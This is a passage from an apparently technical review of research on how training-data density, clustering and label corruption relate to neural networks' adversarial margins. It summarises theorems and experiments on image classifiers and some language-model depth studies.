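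The boundary still doesn't cut through the clusters. Frei and colleagues consider the case $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{d}$, in which each cluster fits in a ball whose radius doesn't grow with the dimension $d$, while the clusters are on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ apart. The trained network and the nearest-neighbour classifier both label new samples correctly, but only the nearest-neighbour classifier has a boundary about as far from the samples as the gap allows. The cluster assumption holds for both classifiers, so it cannot explain how far the boundary is from the samples.

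Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) had already proved a similar result, in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, for training sets whose samples are nearly orthogonal. Every sample in such a set is isolated, yet very small changes can alter the prediction for all of them. Frei and colleagues recover this result by shrinking the noise in their clusters to zero. The distance to the decision boundary scales the same way whether each cluster centre represents one sample or thousands, so it depends on the number of separate directions in the data and not on how many samples lie near each one.

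### Why neurons learn averages

These theorems describe what the final network must be like without identifying it. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjecture that training from very small initial weights leads to a specific network, up to a scaling factor:

$$F(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\text{red}} \mu_j \cdot x\Big) - \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\text{blue}} \mu_j \cdot x\Big)$$

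For centres of length 1, they show that this network withstands changes slightly shorter than $1/\sqrt{k}$ but can be fooled by a slightly longer one. For centres of length $\sqrt{d}$, the threshold is $\sqrt{d/k}$, the same as for the linear classifier.

The explanation concerns the start of training, when the neurons are still small and mainly change direction. A neuron with a positive output weight turns towards the red centres that activate it and away from the blue ones. In an ordinary ReLU network, each active centre pulls equally hard. If a neuron's cosines with two red centres are 0.8 and 0.4, it is closer in direction to the first, but both pull equally hard, so it turns towards their average.

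Min and Vidal propose a different activation function, which raises the output of the ReLU to a power $p$ and divides it by a power of the neuron's length. A centre's pull is then proportional to the cosine raised to the power $p - 1$. With $p = 3$, the pulls of the two centres in the example are in a ratio of four to one, and the neuron turns towards the closer one. With $p = 2$, the pulls are in the same ratio as the components of the neuron's present direction, so the neuron doesn't turn. They expect $p = 3$ to produce a network in which each neuron represents one cluster and the critical distance is $\sqrt{d/2}$, as for the nearest-centre rule.

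Their theorem on training covers only the early phase, for a training set that consists of the exact cluster centres, one sample each. They conjectured that full training reaches these networks and tested this on 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions with 2,000 neurons. At the end of training, the ReLU network was close to $F$, and its large neurons pointed along the two class averages. With $p = 3$, the neurons had learned all ten centres, and the network was much more robust.

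On real images, the theory accounts for only some of the robustness gained from larger values of $p$. Min and Vidal trained networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, so that each digit was a natural cluster within its class. Larger values of $p$ made these networks more robust, but the neurons did not learn the individual digits. Larger values also improved robustness on the ordinary ten-digit task, where the labels hide no clusters of this kind.

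Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, prove the conjecture for ReLU networks in a slightly different setting, with exactly orthogonal centres and fixed output weights, so that only the hidden layer is trained. Their proof follows ordinary gradient descent for a finite number of steps, whereas the theorem of Frei and colleagues applies to a limit that training may approach very slowly. In what they call feature averaging, all the neurons for a class converge to nearly the same direction, in which that class's clusters have almost equal weight. The network then classifies nearly all clean samples correctly, but almost none after an attack of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

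The equal weights depend on the clusters having equal numbers of samples. In Min and Vidal's analysis, each training sample contributes to the pull on a neuron. If the same rule holds when clusters differ in size, a cluster of 100 samples pulls 100 times as hard as a single sample, as in the first step of logistic regression. A ReLU network would then, early in training, give isolated samples small scores and place them close to the boundary. Nobody has proved this for networks at the end of training.

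*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens later in training for a related problem, in which a network predicts a number for each of $n$ exactly orthogonal samples. When the initial weights are tiny, the error stays almost constant for long periods and then drops suddenly. At each drop, one neuron grows and fits a group of samples that the network had not yet fitted. Before it grows, the neuron points along a sum of those samples, each weighted by its target value. The longer that sum, the faster the neuron grows.

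This suggests that large groups tend to come before small ones, and that a sample left out of the early groups may share its neuron with few other samples. But Town and colleagues study squared error and do not measure distances to a decision boundary. Their samples are also all equally far apart, so none is more crowded than another.

### The same data with finer labels

Averaging occurs partly because the labels don't distinguish between clusters of the same class. Li, Pan and colleagues therefore also trained networks to predict which of the $k$ clusters a sample came from. They then obtained the red or blue label by comparing the total probabilities of the red and blue clusters. They prove that with this training each neuron aligns with a single centre, and that changing the prediction requires a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d}$.

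As with adversarial training, the margin changes even though the inputs and their density stay the same. Here finer labels alone increase the distance by a factor of order $\sqrt{k}$.

Finer labels don't guarantee a robust network. Li, Pan and colleagues construct a network that predicts nearly every cluster correctly but is as fragile as an averaging network, because each of its neurons still contains the sum of all the centres in its class. Gradient descent from small weights doesn't reach this network, so the gain in robustness with $k$ labels also comes from implicit bias, which reduces robustness when there are only two labels.

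In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained one 18-layer network on all ten classes and another on the same images sorted into two groups of five. They converted the ten-class output into a two-group prediction and attacked both networks. On both datasets, the network trained on ten labels stayed more accurate as the attacks grew stronger. They also looked for averaging in the last two layers of a CIFAR-10 network. With two labels, the weights for each group were about equally aligned with all five of its classes, whereas with ten labels, each set of weights was aligned mainly with its own class.

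These classes are not tight orthogonal clusters in pixel space, so the experiments show that the pattern also holds outside the theorem's assumptions. But they don't establish that averaging is the main cause of adversarial examples in deep networks. Ten-class labels contain more information than two-class labels and could improve robustness in other ways. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network is also easy to fool even though it is trained on ten labels, so if averaging explains its small margins, the network must be averaging over something finer than the classes.

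### Boundaries in the last hidden layer

Theorems for linear classifiers also apply to the final layer of a deep network, with the activations of the last hidden layer as the inputs. Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, show that the boundary in this activation space can be very close to the samples even when a wide gap separates the classes. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classification, and for two classes it is the loss of logistic regression.

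Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, and its activations are $(101, 10)$ for the only red sample and $(99, 10)$ for the only blue one. The best boundary is the vertical line at 100, which gives each sample a margin of 1. A classifier with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and an intercept $b$ produces this boundary with $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0$ and $b = -100$. But gradient descent treats the intercept as one more weight, on a feature that always equals 1, and in the limit it minimises $w_1^2 + w_2^2 + b^2$. The second feature equals 10 for both samples, so a weight of $-10$ on it has the same effect on their outputs as an intercept of $-100$. The solution that minimises the sum has $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -9.9$ and $b = -0.99$, and its margin is only 0.1.

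The boundary has tilted, and a small change in the second feature is enough to cross it. More generally, suppose all the samples have the same value $\Delta_k$ in each of several perpendicular directions. If $\gamma$ is the best possible margin and $B$ is the intercept after scaling the weights so that the closest scores of the two classes differ by 2, the theorem limits the margin to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{\gamma^2} + B^2 \sum_k \Delta_k^2}}$$

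Moving both samples 100 to the left, to $(1, 10)$ and $(-1, 10)$, makes $B$ zero and restores the margin of 1. This doesn't change the distances between samples, so the margin changes tenfold at the same density. The example resembles the earlier one with unused features, except that here training creates the harmful weight instead of leaving it at its initial value.

Nar and colleagues argue that this situation is common because the activations in the last hidden layer vary in few directions. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on two classes of CIFAR-10. With one optimiser, the activations of that layer's 84 units lay in two dimensions, and with two other training methods, 20 dimensions contained almost all the variation. However, low dimensionality alone does not shrink the margin. If the activations lie in a subspace that passes through the origin, every $\Delta_k$ is zero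 and the limit is $\gamma$.

Li, Ding and Gao report a more favourable result. They argue that the direction of the last layer's weights converges to that of a support vector machine trained on the same activations, if the loss goes to zero. Their proof relies on the theorem for fixed inputs and only briefly addresses how the activations change during training. They checked the result on pairs of classes, using networks whose last hidden layer had two units so that they could plot it. For two CIFAR-10 classes, the boundary passed through or very close to the midpoint between the two clusters.

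This is consistent with boundaries running through the middle of sparse regions, but training created the sparse region here. The two-unit layer also leaves little room for the unused directions that cause the problem in Nar and colleagues' theorem, so the plots are not a good test of that theorem.

In neural collapse, training brings the last-layer activations of each class together at a single point, which further complicates measuring density in this layer. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) studies it for data in which samples of the same class point in similar directions and the two classes point away from each other. The proof also involves averaging, since it requires at least one neuron per class to converge to the average direction of that class. If the collapse is complete, crowded and isolated inputs of a class have the same activations, so they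 are equally far from the boundary in that layer, however far each is from it in pixel space.

A large margin in the last hidden layer does not guarantee a large input margin. Nar and colleagues found this when they trained networks on the differences between the activations of opposite classes, a procedure that gives linear classifiers the largest possible margin. Their first version failed to produce large input margins in networks, and they suggest that the earlier layers can magnify small changes in the input. A second version, which pushed each difference in score towards exactly 1, did produce large input margins. An attack then failed on most images from a pair of CIFAR-10 classes.

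*CÆNL* (2026) proves this caveat by constructing a family of ReLU networks for four examples in a unit square, two in each class. All the networks classify these examples correctly, with the same activations and class scores. One has a boundary 1/4 away from every example. Others add narrow triangular bumps to the function between the examples, so no positive distance is guaranteed for the whole family. Midpoint boundaries and tight clusters in a hidden layer are therefore compatible with any input margin.

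### Unequal density in deep networks

None of these theorems covers crowded and isolated samples in a deep network. Frei and colleagues, Min and Vidal, and Li, Pan and colleagues all draw from each cluster with equal probability and give every cluster the same amount of noise. The clusters therefore have about the same density, so the theorems provide no comparison between dense and sparse ones.

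The proof by Frei and colleagues uses only six properties of the training set, such as near-orthogonality between clusters and the presence of at least one sample in each, and none of them concerns how many samples a cluster has beyond the first. This suggests that, in the limit, a cluster with one sample would have a margin of the same order as a cluster with a thousand, as with logistic regression. But margins of the same order can differ by a constant factor, so one cluster could still have twice the margin of another. Most measurements of density and margin would be meant to detect a difference of that size.

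The theorems on hidden layers also require many dimensions and few clusters, which is an unusual combination. Li, Pan and colleagues assume that the number of dimensions grows at least as fast as $k^{10}$, where $k$ is the number of clusters. Ignoring constants, that is 10 billion dimensions for ten clusters. Their experiment with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions still showed clear averaging, so the assumption is probably stricter than necessary. Frei and colleagues expect their result to hold for many more clusters, including cases where no linear classifier separates the classes, but they have not proved it.

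The theorem also holds only for a limited number of training samples. With exponentially many, some samples of one class would fall near the centre of another class's cluster and act like wrong labels, which the proof does not allow. The results therefore do not cover dense regions with mixed labels, where the arguments for small margins are strongest.

An isolated sample could end up far from a deep network's decision boundary or close to it, depending on how the network fits the sample. If the network fits it late in training with neurons that respond to little else, the boundary could bend around the sample and leave a large margin. If the network fits it by slightly adjusting averages that mostly reflect larger groups, the sample would stay close to the boundary, like the single sample in the logistic regression.

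## Evidence that typical examples lie farther from the boundary

The theorems do not settle how density affects a sample's distance to a deep network's decision boundary, so answering that question requires measurements. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) reports the most detailed earlier results on which examples have large margins. Images that a network classifies easily had larger input and output margins on average than difficult ones, and many of the easy images looked typical of their class. The study did not measure density, so what its results imply about crowded and isolated samples depends on what its difficulty score measures.

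### Prediction depth

The score is the prediction depth, which is computed for each image in three steps from nearest-neighbour votes at successive layers of a trained network.

1. Pass the training images through the network and record their activations at several places, from the raw pixels to the final class probabilities.
2. At each place, find the 30 training images with activations closest to those of the given image, and take the most common label among them.
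3. Find the earliest layer from which every vote agrees with the network's final prediction. The number of that layer is the prediction depth.

Suppose a network predicts "ship", and the votes at layers 0 (the raw pixels) to 4 are plane, ship, truck, ship and ship. The prediction depth is 3 rather than 1 because the vote at layer 2 is for truck. Each vote is compared with the network's prediction, not the correct label, so a wrong prediction also has a depth.

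Baldock and colleagues used two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, and a fully connected network with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units. They trained each architecture on four datasets. For each combination, they trained 250 networks with a random tenth of the training images held out and 25 on the full training set, or 3,300 networks in total. They did not train on altered copies of the images (data augmentation), and the networks' accuracies were modest.

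| Dataset | ResNet18 | VGG16 | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 83% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56% | 45% | 29% |

Several checks suggest that prediction depth measures difficulty. Average prediction depth was lowest for Fashion-MNIST and highest for CIFAR-100, and mislabelled or confusing images tended to have high values. Different random seeds and architectures ranked the images similarly, although the rankings from the two convolutional networks were more alike than those from VGG16 and the fully connected network. Images with low prediction depth were more likely to be classified correctly, and networks trained on different subsets of the data more often gave the same prediction for them.

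Images with a low prediction depth also tended to reach their final prediction early in training. This fits the theory of clustered data, in which a network tends to learn large groups of similar samples before small ones. But an image can be easy to learn for reasons other than the size of its group.

### The margins of easy and difficult images

For the margin experiment, Baldock and colleagues trained 25 VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds and averaged each test image's prediction depth and margins over the networks. Mean prediction depth had a correlation of $-0.69$ with the logarithm of the input margin and $-0.70$ with the logarithm of the output margin. Depth could range from 0 to 14, but no image averaged above 12. Plots for the other datasets and architectures, covering both training and test images, showed a consistent pattern.

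A correlation of $-0.69$ means that a straight-line relationship with depth accounts for about 48% of the variance in the log margin. Margins also varied more among images with low depth. Easy images had larger margins on average, but the margin of an individual easy image could not be predicted closely from its being easy.

The input margins are estimates from the linear approximation, which divides the gap between two class scores by the length of that gap's gradient. When the same rival class determines both margins,

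$$\log(\text{input margin}) \approx \log(\text{output margin}) - \log(\text{gradient length})$$

The two measurements are therefore not independent. If the gradient's length varied little between images, any correlation with the output margin would be almost the same for the estimated input margin. That would explain why the two correlations, $-0.69$ and $-0.70$, are nearly equal, though other patterns could also produce this result.

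The approximation's error tends to grow with the margin, so it could also distort the relationship. The measured difference in margin between easy and difficult images would be too small if the approximation underestimates large margins, as in the ship-and-plane network, and too large if it overestimates them, as in some of Mouton's networks. Searching for actual boundary points near the same images would be a better test.

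Wrong predictions probably contribute to the correlation. The analysis included misclassified images, which made up about 17% of the test set. Predictions at high depth were wrong more often, and Mickisch and colleagues had found that misclassified images lie closer to the boundary. But errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the pattern also held for training images, which networks of this kind usually classify correctly.

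Another reason for caution is that most difficulty scores correlate with one another. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) compared a range of scores using 40 training runs of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. A single underlying component explained most of the variation. They conclude that two scores must correlate quite strongly to be more alike than difficulty scores generally are. Their main comparison did not include input margins or prediction depth, so it gives no exact baseline for the correlation of $-0.69$. Still, that correlation may show only that margin is one more sign of general difficulty.

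Kwok and colleagues also found that scores varied considerably between runs, especially for difficult images. When they ranked the images twice, each time by average score over a different set of five runs, the median change in rank was 3 to 10% of the dataset's size. Averaging over 25 networks, as in the margin experiment, reduces this noise, but an image's margin in a single network could still be quite different from its average.

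### Training with a small output margin

Baldock and colleagues also tried to change the margin deliberately. They expected a network with very small output margins to separate the classes only in its last layers, which would mean high prediction depths. To reduce the output margins, they replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with a zero-margin hinge loss. For an image with correct class $i$ and class scores $z_1, \dots, z_C$, it is

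$$\ell = \sum_{j \neq i} \max(0,\; z_j - z_i)$$

The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which must be a slip, because that order would penalise correct predictions. The loss is zero as soon as the correct class has the highest score, so minimising it doesn't require widening the gap between the two scores any further. Cross-entropy, by contrast, keeps falling as the gap grows.

They also trained with gradient descent on the full training set in very small steps, instead of the usual stochastic gradient descent on small batches with a large initial learning rate. This takes a lot of computation, so they trained VGG16 only to tell horses from deer, using 4,096 images.

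| Loss | Gradient descent | Accuracy | Mean output margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Small batches | 87.6% | 16 |
| Cross-entropy | Full training set | 86.7% | 11 |
| Zero-margin hinge | Small batches | 83.9% | 0.06 |
| Zero-margin hinge | Full training set | 69.5% | 0.0002 |

With both changes, the output margin was about 80,000 times smaller than with standard training. As predicted, the nearest-neighbour votes separated the training images accurately only in the last layers. In most layers, they were hardly more accurate than in an untrained network.

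However, this is weak evidence that margins and prediction depth are causally linked. With the hinge loss and small batches, the output margin was already about 270 times smaller than with standard training, yet the classes did not separate unusually late. The network with both changes also learned much less, since guessing would give 50% accuracy on two classes. Its early layers may simply have stayed close to their random initial state. Baldock and colleagues acknowledge that many unknown factors may have contributed.

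The experiment is even weaker evidence about distance to the boundary because it measured only output margins. Scaling down the class scores would shrink these margins without moving the boundary or changing which examples are neighbours in a hidden layer.

### Four kinds of difficulty

An image's prediction depth can differ depending on whether the image is in the training set or held out. For a held-out image, the depth reflects how early the network settles on a class without having seen the label. For a training image, it reflects how early the network connects the image with others that have the same label. Baldock and colleagues combine the two depths to distinguish four extreme cases, which they illustrate with CIFAR-10 birds.

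| Depth when held out | Depth in training | Kind of example | Birds of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds flying against a blue background, which resemble aeroplanes |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare subgroups |

An image can have a large margin without being typical of its own class, as with a bird that looks like an aeroplane. When such an image is held out, networks predict the wrong class early and consistently. Its low depth suggests that its margin is probably large, even though the prediction is wrong. In the comparison of test images, it would appear alongside the garden birds. Mislabelled images are of the same kind, and may have many close neighbours, most with a different label.

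Rare subgroups, which are the most relevant to isolated samples, had high depths both in training and when held out, and examples with high depth had small margins on average. If rare examples are also isolated, this contradicts the view that isolated samples lie far from the boundary. But the study doesn't report margins separately for the four kinds, and the ambiguous images include unclear photographs that could have many neighbours.

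For images that are ambiguous without their label, an early layer can be more accurate than the complete network. Baldock and colleagues took the 100 most extreme examples and replaced the network's prediction with the nearest-neighbour vote in layer 4, which raised accuracy from 25% to 98%. Part of this gain comes from how the images were selected. They have a low depth in training, which means that their neighbours in early layers already tend to share their label, so a vote among those neighbours should usually be right. Finding such images also requires their labels, so the method cannot be applied directly to new images.

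### What a neighbour vote says about density

A nearest-neighbour vote is closer to a measure of purity than to a measure of density. Suppose $k_c$ of an image's $k$ nearest neighbours belong to class $c$, and the farthest of the $k$ is at distance $r$. With $n$ training samples in $d$ dimensions, the estimated density of class $c$ divided by the density of all samples is

$$\frac{k_c \,/\, (n\,c_d\,r^d)}{k \,/\, (n\,c_d\,r^d)} = \frac{k_c}{k}$$

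The distance $r$ cancels, so a crowded image and an isolated one could both have a prediction depth of 0.

Density can still affect the vote indirectly. In a sparse region, the 30 nearest neighbours are farther away, so they are more likely to include members of other classes. In *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors*, Schneider (2023) looked inside three networks trained on ImageNet to see whether pure neighbourhoods are in fact dense.

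For each test image, Schneider found the three nearest training images by their activations in a late layer. He counted how many had the same label and calculated their average distance. The correlation between the two was negative in all three networks, so neighbourhoods with more matching labels tended to be denser. Misclassified images also had slightly more distant neighbours than correctly classified ones.

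| Network | Correlation of purity with distance | Mean distance, correct images | Mean distance, misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | $-0.35$ | 3.985 | 4.099 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | $-0.49$ | 1.434 | 1.565 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | $-0.29$ | 3.588 | 3.614 |

These relationships are modest. A straight line relating purity to distance would account for between 8% and 24% of the variance. Misclassified images are 0.7% to 9% farther from their neighbours. The difference in density this implies depends on the dimension of the data. In 20 dimensions, it would make a region between 1.2 and 5.7 times less dense.

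Schneider concludes that decision boundaries lie where training data are sparse. He did not measure distances to the boundary, but one of his results gives indirect evidence about them. His method for improving predictions averages a network's output for an image, weighted at 88% by default, with its outputs for the image's three nearest neighbours. If the outputs are probabilities, the predicted class can change only when its lead over another class is at most $0.12/0.88$, or about 0.14. The images whose predictions changed were therefore nearly tied between two classes. Their neighbours were even farther away, at an average distance of 4.152 in ResNet-34, 1.663 in ConvNeXt-Tiny and 3.668 in MobileNetV3-Large.

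This supports the view that uncertain predictions come from inputs that fall in sparse regions of a hidden layer. However, an input whose top two classes get nearly equal scores is not necessarily close to the decision boundary in input space. Training also partly determines the density in a hidden layer. Some classes may be both more compact and easier to recognise than others, which would produce the same correlation even if density made no difference within a class.

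It is tempting to join the two findings. Easy images have larger margins, and pure neighbourhoods tend to be denser, so perhaps dense regions have larger margins. But correlations don't combine so simply. Suppose, generously, that low prediction depth and purity were the same quantity, with a correlation of 0.69 with margin and 0.49 with density. The correlation between density and margin could then be anywhere in the range

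$$0.69 \times 0.49 \;\pm\; \sqrt{(1-0.69^2)(1-0.49^2)}$$

which runs from $-0.29$ to 0.97. If density and margin were related only through purity, the correlation would be 0.34. If easy images do sit in dense regions, then, the margin experiment counts against the view that dense clusters lie near the boundary. The available measurements make that the likelier conclusion, but they don't rule out the opposite one.

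### Adversarial distance as a score for typicality

*Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* tests whether an example's distance to the decision boundary agrees with other measures of how well a dataset represents that example. It uses adversarial distance, the length of the smallest change an attack can find that alters the network's prediction.

Two of the four other scores are the average confidence of a group of networks and the agreement between them. The third, holdout retraining, measures how much a network's output for a training image changes after further training on different images. The fourth uses differential privacy, a training method that adds noise and limits the influence of each sample, which prevents the network from memorising rare examples. The score is the strongest privacy protection at which the network still classifies an image reliably.

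The five scores correlated strongly overall on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On the three smaller datasets, adversarial distance correlated very strongly with holdout retraining. The researchers suggest that both measure distance to the boundary, one by moving the image and the other by moving the boundary, so their correlation is weak evidence about typicality. Adversarial distance's correlations with agreement between networks and with the privacy score are more informative, because neither score requires a search for the boundary.

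Human judgements provide a more independent check. About 400 people assessed over 100,000 images. Each person saw grids of nine images of the same class and chose either the best or the worst example in each. For MNIST, 25% of the images chosen as worst were in the lowest tenth by adversarial distance, compared with the 10% expected by chance. People often chose images with a large adversarial distance as the best, but these choices were less reliable. When 50 people saw the same grids, they agreed on the best image only 27% of the time, compared with 80% for the worst.

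So images that look typical to people tend to lie farther from the boundary. The title mentions density, but none of the five scores is based on the number of neighbours or the distance to them. *It Is All About Data (2023)*, a survey of how training data affect robustness, reports several studies that find adversarial examples mostly in low-density regions, where networks have few samples from which to learn an accurate boundary. But one method in the survey identifies low density by how small an alteration causes a misclassification. This method assumes the relationship between density and margin, so its results cannot be evidence for it.

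The digit 1 in MNIST is a clear exception. Networks classified ones with very high confidence, but the ones had small adversarial distances. A handwritten 1 is usually a thin stroke, so two of them often differ in relatively few pixels, and ones are probably crowded in pixel space. If so, they are crowded, typical samples near the boundary. The small distances may be due to vector length rather than density, since an image with few bright pixels is a short vector, and in a ReLU network without bias terms, the margin shrinks in proportion to the input's length.

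Some images of the digit 1 have serifs, the small strokes at the ends of the main line. These images scored poorly on the differential privacy measure, as expected for a small group, but ranked in the better half on a combination of the other measures. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* calls such groups uncommon submodes. Their images resemble one another, so they aren't isolated. Being rare in the dataset also doesn't necessarily make an image difficult for an ordinary network.

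Networks agree on memorised exceptions, such as Fashion-MNIST shirts that look like dresses or shorts, and are confident about them. But these images score poorly under differential privacy and lie relatively close to the boundary, so high confidence in an unusual training image doesn't mean that it is far from the boundary.

The choice of training examples also affected margins. Networks trained on 5,000 well-represented images from Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 had about twice the average adversarial distance of networks trained on 5,000 outliers. MNIST showed no significant difference. Many of the outliers in the first two datasets were ambiguous or mislabeled, which could explain the smaller margins without any effect of density. The networks trained on well-represented images were about as robust as a network trained on the whole dataset.

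### Later work and larger models

Baldock and colleagues expected their results to extend to larger models and to tasks other than image classification, but left testing this to others. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the margin measurement on a larger model. More recent studies examine prediction depth or similar quantities but don't measure margins.

In *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025) calculated prediction depth for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in a VGG16 network with about 90% accuracy. They compared it with neighbourhood purity in pixel space and with disagreement among human labellers. Images that were easy by all three measures were mostly aeroplanes and ships.

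The three standards also disagreed on some images. Some had pure neighbourhoods in pixel space and were easy for people, but the network settled on a class only in its late layers. These images often had cluttered backgrounds or contained text. In contrast, the network settled very early on "ship" for a picture of a truck without a cabin. Prediction depth therefore doesn't simply reflect the labels of an image's neighbours in pixel space. Even a firm relationship between prediction depth and margin would not show that purity in pixel space predicts margin, and a conclusion about density would also require a link between purity and density.

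Language models have many more layers, and the results for them are mixed. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) studied four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used a trained probe to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from each layer's activations, and recorded the first layer where the model's final choice ranked near the top. Punctuation and function words such as "the" reached the top ranks in earlier layers than nouns, verbs and adjectives did. When the answer to a factual question had several tokens, the first token took more layers than the rest.

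That resembles the result for images, but token frequency may explain part of it. In one of the models, Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the first layer's top predictions but only about a third of the final ones. Nearly 80% of those early predictions later changed. A common word can therefore appear early because the model predicts it by default before using much of the context.

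In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found no sign that models use more layers for harder mathematics problems or for questions with more reasoning steps. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1, including the 70-billion-parameter version, and skipped layers to see how much later computation depended on them. The second half of the network mostly refined the prediction for the current token.

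The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Gupta and colleagues recorded when a probe could read the final answer, whereas Csordás and colleagues measured which layers influenced later computation. A mathematics problem can also be difficult because it needs many steps, while an image can be difficult because it resembles two classes.

Neither result transfers easily to input margins, because text consists of separate tokens and has no direct equivalent of a slight change to every pixel. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* suggests holdout retraining as a substitute for adversarial distance in such tasks, because it needs only a second set of training data and a way to compare two outputs. The evidence that it tracks adversarial distance comes from small image datasets, but on ImageNet adversarial distance was more closely related to the networks' confidence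 and agreement.

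## Evidence on isolated and corrupted samples

Networks tend to place typical images farther from the decision boundary, but the studies that found this didn't separately examine samples that are far from all others. Theunissen and colleagues came closer to doing so in *The Missing Margin* (extended version, 2023). They corrupted the training data in two ways. They gave some images wrong labels, so that they sat among images of another class, and replaced others with pure noise, which on MNIST put them far from every image of another class. Both kinds of sample had smaller input margins than ordinary images. These results are the most direct evidence against the view that isolated samples lie far from the boundary, but noise is an unusual kind of isolated sample. A limited search found no replication from 2025 or 2026.

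### The networks and the two kinds of corruption

For MNIST, the researchers used fully connected networks with a single hidden layer of 100 to 10,000 units. For CIFAR-10, they used convolutional networks with four convolutional layers and varied the number of channels in the first layer from 10 to 64. They trained networks of each size on a clean training set, one with wrong labels, and one with noise images.

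The researchers corrupted 20% of the 55,000 MNIST training images and 10% of the 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They used a lower share for CIFAR-10 because fitting more corrupted photographs would have required much larger networks. They chose each wrong label at random from the other classes. To make a noise image, they drew every pixel value from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the original image's pixels, and kept the original label. A noise image made from a 7 therefore has roughly the same brightness and contrast as the 7, but not its shape.

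The networks had no weight decay, dropout or early stopping to keep them from fitting the corrupted samples. Nearly all of them classified their whole training set correctly, and the highest training error was below 6%. The MNIST networks needed 1,000 epochs to fit the wrong labels, compared with 100 for the other two training sets.

The researchers then used constrained optimisation to measure the margins of 10,000 random training samples per network. They included only samples for which the network predicted the training label, even if that label was wrong.

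### How the margins compared

| Samples | Mean margin on MNIST | Mean margin on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, wide network trained with noise images | About the same as in a clean training set | About the same as in a clean training set |
| Noise images | Smaller than for clean images in the same network | Much smaller than for clean images in the same network |
| Clean images, network trained with wrong labels | Much smaller than in a clean training set, and smaller than for noise images | Much smaller than in a clean training set |
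| Mislabelled images | Smallest of all | About as small as for noise images |

Wrong labels reduced the margins of nearby clean images, whereas noise images had little effect on other samples. In narrow MNIST networks, however, clean images had slightly smaller margins when the training set contained noise. Theunissen and colleagues suggest that fitting the noise used up some of the network's limited capacity, which would explain why the difference disappeared in wide networks.

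Mean margins increased with width for every kind of sample on both datasets. The training images and their density were the same at every width, so density cannot explain this increase. The increase is consistent with earlier work. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli et al., 2022) found that networks barely large enough to fit their training data have boundaries broken into many small regions, while very wide networks have relatively few regions. But corrupted samples still had smaller margins than clean ones in the widest networks.

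On MNIST, the noise images all had fairly similar margins. The margins of mislabelled images varied widely, and some were extremely small in wide networks.

Mouton repeated the comparison with the linear approximation and found nearly the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't depend on the solver. The order of the groups was also mostly the same in the hidden layers, although on CIFAR-10 the noise images had even smaller margins than the mislabelled ones. The effect of width was less stable there. Hidden margins on MNIST shrank as the networks became wider, but this trend mostly disappeared without the usual normalisation.

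### Wrong labels and the nearest opposite class

A sample's margin can be no larger than its distance to the nearest sample of another class. Theunissen and colleagues measured this distance for 10,000 training images before and after changing the labels, to see how much wrong labels reduce it. On MNIST, the distance fell drastically for many images, both clean and mislabelled, but on CIFAR-10 most reductions were slight.

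They also selected the 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabelled images with the smallest margins in one of the widest MNIST networks, and computed the distances between them. The images with the very smallest margins tended to lie close to one another. This also helps explain why mislabelled images had smaller margins than clean ones. A mislabelled 7 in a cluster of sevens has neighbours with a different label on nearly every side, while a clean 7 is at risk of a small margin only if one of the less common mislabelled images is nearby.

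Theunissen and colleagues concluded that being close to samples with other labels was a significant cause of the small margins. Mouton's later analysis suggests that this closeness explains only part of them. For the widest network on each dataset, Mouton plotted the measured margins of 10,000 samples against each sample's distance to the nearest sample from another class and fitted a straight line.

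| Network | Share of the variance in margin explained ($R^2$) | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Widest MNIST network with wrong labels | 0.171 | 0.41 |
| Widest CIFAR-10 network with wrong labels | 0.106 | 0.33 |

Other factors therefore accounted for more than 80% of the variation in margin. The margins were also about a tenth of the limit. On MNIST, the relationship was strongest for samples at a distance of less than 2 from the opposite class, where the limit allows only small margins.

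Even these modest correlations may overstate the relationship among ordinary images, because the regression pooled clean and mislabelled samples. Mislabelled images tend to have both smaller margins and closer opposite-class neighbours, which would produce a positive correlation in the pooled data even if neither group had one on its own. On the other hand, a straight line fits an upper limit badly, since samples with a high limit can have large or small margins. Mouton says the analysis does not satisfactorily explain why some samples have smaller margins than others.

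### Noise images far from every other class

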